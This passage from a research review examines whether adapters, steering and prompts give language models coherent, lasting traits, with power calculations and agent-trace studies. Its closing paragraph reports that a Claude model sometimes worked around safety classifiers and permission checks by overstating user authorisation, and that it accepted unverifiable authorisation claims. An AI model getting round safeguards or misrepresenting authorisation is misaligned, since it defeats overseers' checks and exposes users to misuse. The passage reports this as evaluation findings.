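Suppose, with invented values, that α = −0.5 and β = 0.5. An adapter that shows the trait in 50% of answers on its training subject will show it in 31% of answers on other subjects. One that reaches 90% on its training subject will reach 56% on others. Both adapters lie on the same line, so the second has learned the trait more strongly, but its higher score on other subjects could be mistaken for better generalisation. Comparing an adapter with a prompt could lead to the same mistake.

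Comparing methods at the same strength of behaviour on the training subject would not hide a real difference in how much the behaviour spreads to other subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three layers near the end of the network, the line relating spread to strength became flatter for unsafe answers, so the behaviour spread less at the same strength once the model had learned it well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. The researchers also steered at different layers and strengths, but the slopes were too noisy to show a trend.

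These lines describe training strength and ratings of text, so they are not evidence that self-report and behaviour share a cause. They do give a reason to match the methods on familiar questions before testing them on new tasks.

### Stronger baselines and controls

A prompt baseline needs several wordings. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one attribute in a persona, such as risk tolerance, shifted a model's choices. In all six models they tested this way, patterns learned under one wording predicted choices under a new wording less well than patterns estimated afresh. Two methods matched in strength under one wording may therefore not be matched under another.

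A fair test should also compare against a better form of steering than one constant vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained steering methods to copy this pattern by setting a different strength for each token. These methods beat ordinary steering, especially when answers had to be fluent, and compared well with prompting on persona tests.

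Both kinds of internal change need to be tested on tasks unlike the ones used to produce them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) derived 36 vectors from prompts about style and found that the traits weakened considerably when the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Similarly, *character trained models can struggle to generalise* found that models with character-trained adapters lost much of their character in emails.

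A fair test needs several controls of each kind, whether random directions or control adapters, because the result can depend on the random seed. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared a meaningful direction with random ones in Gemma. The comparison gave the expected result with some random seeds but not with the default seed, so a study that tried only one seed could have reported either result.

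### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training different adapters for one base model can make it coherently cautious or bold. In an illustrative design, the researcher writes 200 profiles of people who differ in caution. Age, interests and manner of speaking vary independently of caution, so a timid tone does not indicate a cautious person.

For each profile, a larger model generates 500 choices about money, travel and health. The choices contain no self-descriptions and no words such as "careful" or "risky". The three methods use the same material:

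- An adapter trains on the 500 choices.
- A steering vector is the average activation on those choices minus the average over all profiles.
- A prompt contains a description of the profile and 20 of the choices, in three different wordings.

The researcher then gives all the models new choices about money, travel and health, and adjusts the adapters and vectors until each profile picks the cautious option about as often as it does under prompting. Adjusting the prompt instead would be harder. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that words such as "slightly" gave only limited control over how strongly a prompted model expressed an emotion. The researcher discards any setting that garbles more than a small share of answers.

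Self-report comes from a questionnaire, repeated in ten conversations. Behaviour comes from four held-out tasks, each repeated in twenty further conversations:

- In the card game, the score is the number of cards left face down.
- In a request to clear disk space, it is the share of files that the model backs up before deleting.
- In a travel plan, it is the number of spare minutes between connections.
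- In a coding job, it is the number of tests the model runs before submitting.

A program counts these actions, so a cautious tone does not count. None of the prompts mentions caution. The main test takes 54,000 conversations, most of them short: 90 for each of 200 profiles under each of three methods.

The controls are 20 adapters trained on choices mixed at random from all the profiles, 20 random vectors of the same length as the real steering vectors, and 20 prompts describing people without mentioning caution. If the control adapters differ from one another in the card game as much as the trait adapters do, the differences among the trait adapters come from the training process and not from the profiles. The researcher also retrains 50 of the trait adapters with a new random seed to measure the noise from training. These repeats do not count as 50 extra individuals, because each has the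 same profile as the original adapter.

To test persistence, the researcher repeats one task after 60 turns of unrelated conversation. The researcher tests prompted models both with only the original prompt, far back in the context, and with a reminder added just before the task. If the reminder makes them as consistent as the models with adapters, the adapters' advantage is that they work without a reminder.

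### How many adapters

The number of adapters depends on the smallest correlation that would matter. On the Fisher's z scale, a correlation across n adapters has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting r at the usual 5% level, the study needs

n = [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]² + 3.

For r = .3, z is .3095, and the formula gives 85 adapters after rounding up.

| Correlation to detect | Adapters needed |
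|---|---|
| .2 | 194 |
| .3 | 85 |
| .4 | 47 |

A human-sized effect would take the fewest adapters to detect. By the earlier calculation, a human trait score correlates at about .41 with the average of twenty acts, and 47 adapters would probably be enough to detect a correlation of that size. Handa and colleagues had five adapters per model, one for each trait, which is too few to give a useful estimate of any correlation. The 100 adapters in *Personality in weight space* were enough to detect a correlation of about .28.

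Noise raises the requirement. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the behavioural score has one of .70, a true correlation of .30 shrinks to

.30 × √(.80 × .70) = .22,

and detecting it takes 154 adapters. Twenty repetitions of a task are enough for a reliability of about .70 if single repetitions correlate at only .10.

Showing that adapters beat prompts is harder than showing that adapters work. With 200 profiles per method, treated as independent samples, the study could reliably detect a difference between a correlation of .10 for prompts and one of about .36 for adapters, but it would often miss a smaller difference. A significant correlation for adapters and a non-significant one for prompts would not show that adapters are better, because the two correlations could be nearly equal.

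Spreading the profiles over several base models would guard against a result peculiar to one model's training. The average within-model correlation from three models with 67 adapters each is almost as precise as the correlation from one model with 200, provided the true correlation is similar in all three.

### Which results would favour which answer

The researcher has to state the expected direction for each task before running it. The most important results are then the correlation across adapters between self-report and the average of the four behavioural scores, and the average correlation across adapters between pairs of tasks.

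| Adapters | Prompts at matched strength | Answer it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Both correlations at least .3 | Both near zero | Training gives coherent traits that prompts do not |
| Both correlations at least .3 | About the same | Traits can be coherent, but training is not necessary |
| Tasks agree, self-report unrelated | Either | Training gives a behavioural trait that the questionnaire misses |
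| Self-report follows the profiles, tasks do not agree | Either | Training changes self-description more than conduct |
| Neither follows the profiles outside money, travel and health | Either | Training gives habits tied to familiar subjects |

Activation steering belongs in the same comparison. If steering vectors did as well as adapters, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations would be enough to produce a coherent trait. If adapters did better, their ability to change the activations differently for different inputs would probably matter.

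A null result would also be informative, as long as the adapters had learned their profiles on the familiar subjects. With 200 adapters and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% interval would run from −.14 to .14, which would rule out anything close to human-level coherence on these tasks. The adapters might still show some coherence on a different questionnaire or other tasks.

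## Records of agents at work

AI agents leave a record of every step they take, including the commands they run, the files they open and the messages they write. Researchers have begun to look for traits in these records instead of designing personality tests. The tasks are ordinary work, such as fixing software or handling a customer's request.

### Filtering recorded runs for traits

Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 published runs and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out the model's actions. The researchers call their method A-B-D, for agent behavioural data.

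They calculated 318 features of each run. Another model labelled every step with categories such as planning, reasoning or executing, and 211 of the features describe how often each behaviour occurs and what follows it. The other 107 describe wording, such as the share of words like "we" or "never".

A model that mostly fixed software will look different from one that mostly served customers, even if the two have the same habits. The researchers therefore fitted the equation

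feature = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + noise

and subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from every run. The equation needs the model effect because a harness that runs mostly one model would otherwise absorb that model's habits, and the subtraction would erase them.

This correction assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If one harness makes only Claude models plan more, the extra planning stays in the data and looks like a Claude trait. Harness effects can be large. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that could identify which of 14 models was browsing a website from its actions on the page, with an F1 of up to 0.96, but the classifier failed when only the harness changed. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) found that three proprietary coding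 agents behaved far more uniformly across tasks than three Llama agents. All the Llama agents ran in the same harness, so the researchers could not tell whether the models or the harness caused the gap.

After the correction, Zhao and colleagues applied three filters in turn.

| Filter | Minimum | Features left, of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half stability within one kind of task | .70 | 179 |
| Average correlation between kinds of task | .30 | 118 |
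| Intraclass correlation (share of variation between models) | .10 | 79 |

The last two thresholds are low. Suppose a feature correlates at .30 between two kinds of task, and one model scores higher than another on the first. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the same model also scores higher on the second is

½ + arcsin(.30)/π = .60,

compared with .50 for a coin toss. Some features do much better. The tendency to plan in two consecutive steps correlates at .65 across kinds of task, which raises the chance to .73. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over all 12 kinds of task gives even a feature at the threshold a reliability of .84, though this does not help to predict how a model will handle one new kind of work.

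Zhao and colleagues took the .30 figure from research on people, where it usually refers to single acts. The test was easier for the models because each of their scores averages many runs.

### Six factors

Of the 79 surviving features, 31 are about behaviour and 48 are about wording. Factor analysis grouped the behavioural features into two factors and the wording features into four.

| Factor | What a high scorer does | High | Low |
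|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
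| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6, MiniMax M2.1 |

The factors are narrower than their names suggest. A model counts as "responsible" if it writes politely and inclusively, whether or not it takes care with the user's files. Only the first two factors concern how the model works through a task, and even they depend on what it writes down. A model that plans in private reasoning missing from the record would score low on planfulness. This might partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scores below average, though GPT-4.1, which does no private reasoning, also scores low.

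The labels behind these two factors are also unreliable. In 56 steps labelled by both the labelling model and a person, the model found planning in 22 and the person in 11. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. The filters can't catch this kind of error. If the labelling model wrongly labels a turn of phrase as planning, it will do so on every task, and the error will look like a stable trait of the models that use that phrase.

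Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the results under two names with separate scores, apparently by oversight, which allows an informal retest. On five factors the two sets of scores differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, whereas two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, so that factor is probably not a trait of the model. It was also the least stable factor when the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged in every repeat.

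### Self-reports and the effect of training

The factors barely correlate with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation is .11, and none of the correlations is significant after correction for the number of tests. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average of about .10 by chance.

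The pairs that should match correlate no better. Energetic models score slightly higher on self-reported extraversion (r = .07), and models with a polite, inclusive style score slightly lower on self-reported agreeableness (r = −.20). The first correlation has a 95% interval from about −.18 to .31, so a link as strong as the one in people is only just possible. Part of the mismatch may come from the pairing, because starting sentences with "Great" is a weak measure of extraversion.

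Models with different training thus behave differently in ways that recur across tasks, which suggests that training as a whole can produce recurring traits. Newer models, for example, tend to plan more (r = .42 with release date) and to use "we" and "please" less (r = −.68). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse execution over conversation. But the models also differ in size, architecture and original training data, and the comparison can't separate these causes. It also can't show whether developers instilled the traits they intended, because nobody recorded which traits those were.

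### Working habits with the same tools

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the harness problem by giving 18 models the same instructions and the same four tools. Each model ran three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip for a simulated user. Another model classified every run on 23 habits, including whether the agent asked questions, searched the web and stated its assumptions. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often filled in missing details without mentioning it.

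To test whether the habits carry over to other tasks, the researchers built one profile of each model from a tenth of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the rest. The closest match was the right model 80% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This is stronger evidence of recurring traits than the A-B-D factors, because the researchers tested the profiles on tasks they had not used to build them.

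Asking models directly about these habits worked better than asking about the Big Five. A model's description of its usual behaviour matched what it most often did on 51% of the habits, against 33% for random answers. Random answers are a weak baseline, though, because a model could beat them by describing how assistants typically behave rather than its own behaviour.

Song and colleagues also tried to change the habits by telling Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each one, which raised the average frequency of those behaviours from 4% to 23%. The effect varied widely by habit. Instructions to use decorative symbols raised their use from 17% to 98%, but instructions to cite sources throughout raised citation only from 4% to 7%.

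Fine-tuning had even less effect. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model whose behaviour differed most from Gemma's. They tested the adapters on 17 new tasks and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two models show every behaviour equally often.

| Model | Similarity to Opus 5 | Similarity to original Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | .604 | 1 |
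| Supervised fine-tuning | .601 | .908 |
| DPO | .607 | .932 |

The 95% intervals rule out either method closing more than about a tenth of the gap. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether an adapter can transfer a way of working, and it is discouraging. However, the training was very light, with 27 weight updates for supervised fine-tuning and 75 for DPO. The data may also have been poorly suited to teaching a way of working. A decision to search the web takes up a few tokens in a transcript of thousands, so a model can fit the transcript quite well without learning when to search. Dhoot and colleagues had more success with risk aversion, using training prompts that presented decisions calling for that trait.

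### The assistant persona in long coding sessions

A coding agent may work for hours and take thousands of steps, while most persona experiments use much shorter conversations. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the assistant persona lasts through these long sessions. Volunteers donated 57 sessions from two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied the context at various points in a session, used the copy to ask the model a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", then discarded the copy so that the question didn't affect the session.

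A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a plainly stated preference for Python, to 3, for an answer such as "I don't have preferences". As a control, the model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. The researchers defined drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. The models still identified themselves correctly, but their answers changed mainly on questions about their preferences, experiences and relationship with the user. Claude wrote the transcript, so for other companies' models the test measures how far they pick up another model's manner rather than how far they drift in their own sessions.

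Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed by the first step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. Across all 57 sessions, the difference from a fresh chat was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards, so "drift", which suggests a gradual loss of character, is the wrong word. Parts of an unrelated session had about the same effect as the real one. Compaction, in which the software summarises old context to save space, made no reliable difference. The assistant seems to have one manner for fresh chats and another for coding work, which it keeps fairly steadily.

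The size of the effect also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 answering in all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 in the main judge's scores but −0.12 in a GPT judge's. The judges' rankings of models by drift were more similar. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest average gap of any model in the multi-session tests (1.20), and GPT-6 had almost none (0.01).

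### What the drift cost, and what reversed it

To measure a practical drawback, the researchers asked models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the real session, the four Claude models broke this instruction more often and wrote much longer replies. The table shows the reply lengths alongside the persona scores from the same session.

| Model | Persona score after filler | Persona score after session | Length of reply, relative to filler |
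|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 6.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 7.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.9 times |

Opus 4.1 lengthened its replies most, although its persona score did not fall, and the model with the largest fall in score lengthened its replies least. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Opus 4.1 already expressed preferences freely after filler, so its score had little room to drop. But in these models, a change in self-description poorly predicted whether the model would follow a simple instruction.

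The models' work did not clearly get worse. They continued a coding task somewhat better after the real session than after an unrelated one, which Ding and colleagues attribute to useful information in the context. A small check on new tasks showed no consistent effect.

A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the original manner. It consisted of a statement that the model was an AI assistant without preferences and one example of a bare command. In a test on Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average persona score from 1.54 to 2.91. Equally short exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly interruption would have produced part of the gain. The rest is unsurprising, because the reminder more or less specifies the answers that score 3.

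Activation steering did not have the same effect. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3 32B along the assistant axis, its internal reading moved back towards the default assistant, but the persona score fell slightly instead of recovering. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, and did not check fluency. Still, the result is a concrete example of how restoring the reading can fail to restore the behaviour, which is a problem for activation capping. They did not test trained adapters, so it remains open whether an adapter that lowers openness for 15 turns of chat would still do so after thousands of steps of coding.

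### Trained character in released models

Developers can see which training produced a habit, information that the A-B-D records leave out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of one such habit. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful and enthusiastic, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model better at it. The reward turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

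ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes a mention about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.

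Training a model to play a character can therefore change its behaviour even when nobody has asked for that character, and the change can remain after the character is gone. But OpenAI traced a verbal tic, and its account does not establish whether the intended traits, such as a passion for critical thinking, spread in the same way or affected any decisions.

Developers examine conduct more directly when they assess new versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, but less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A single trait of carefulness would not predict this mixture. While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or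 faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.
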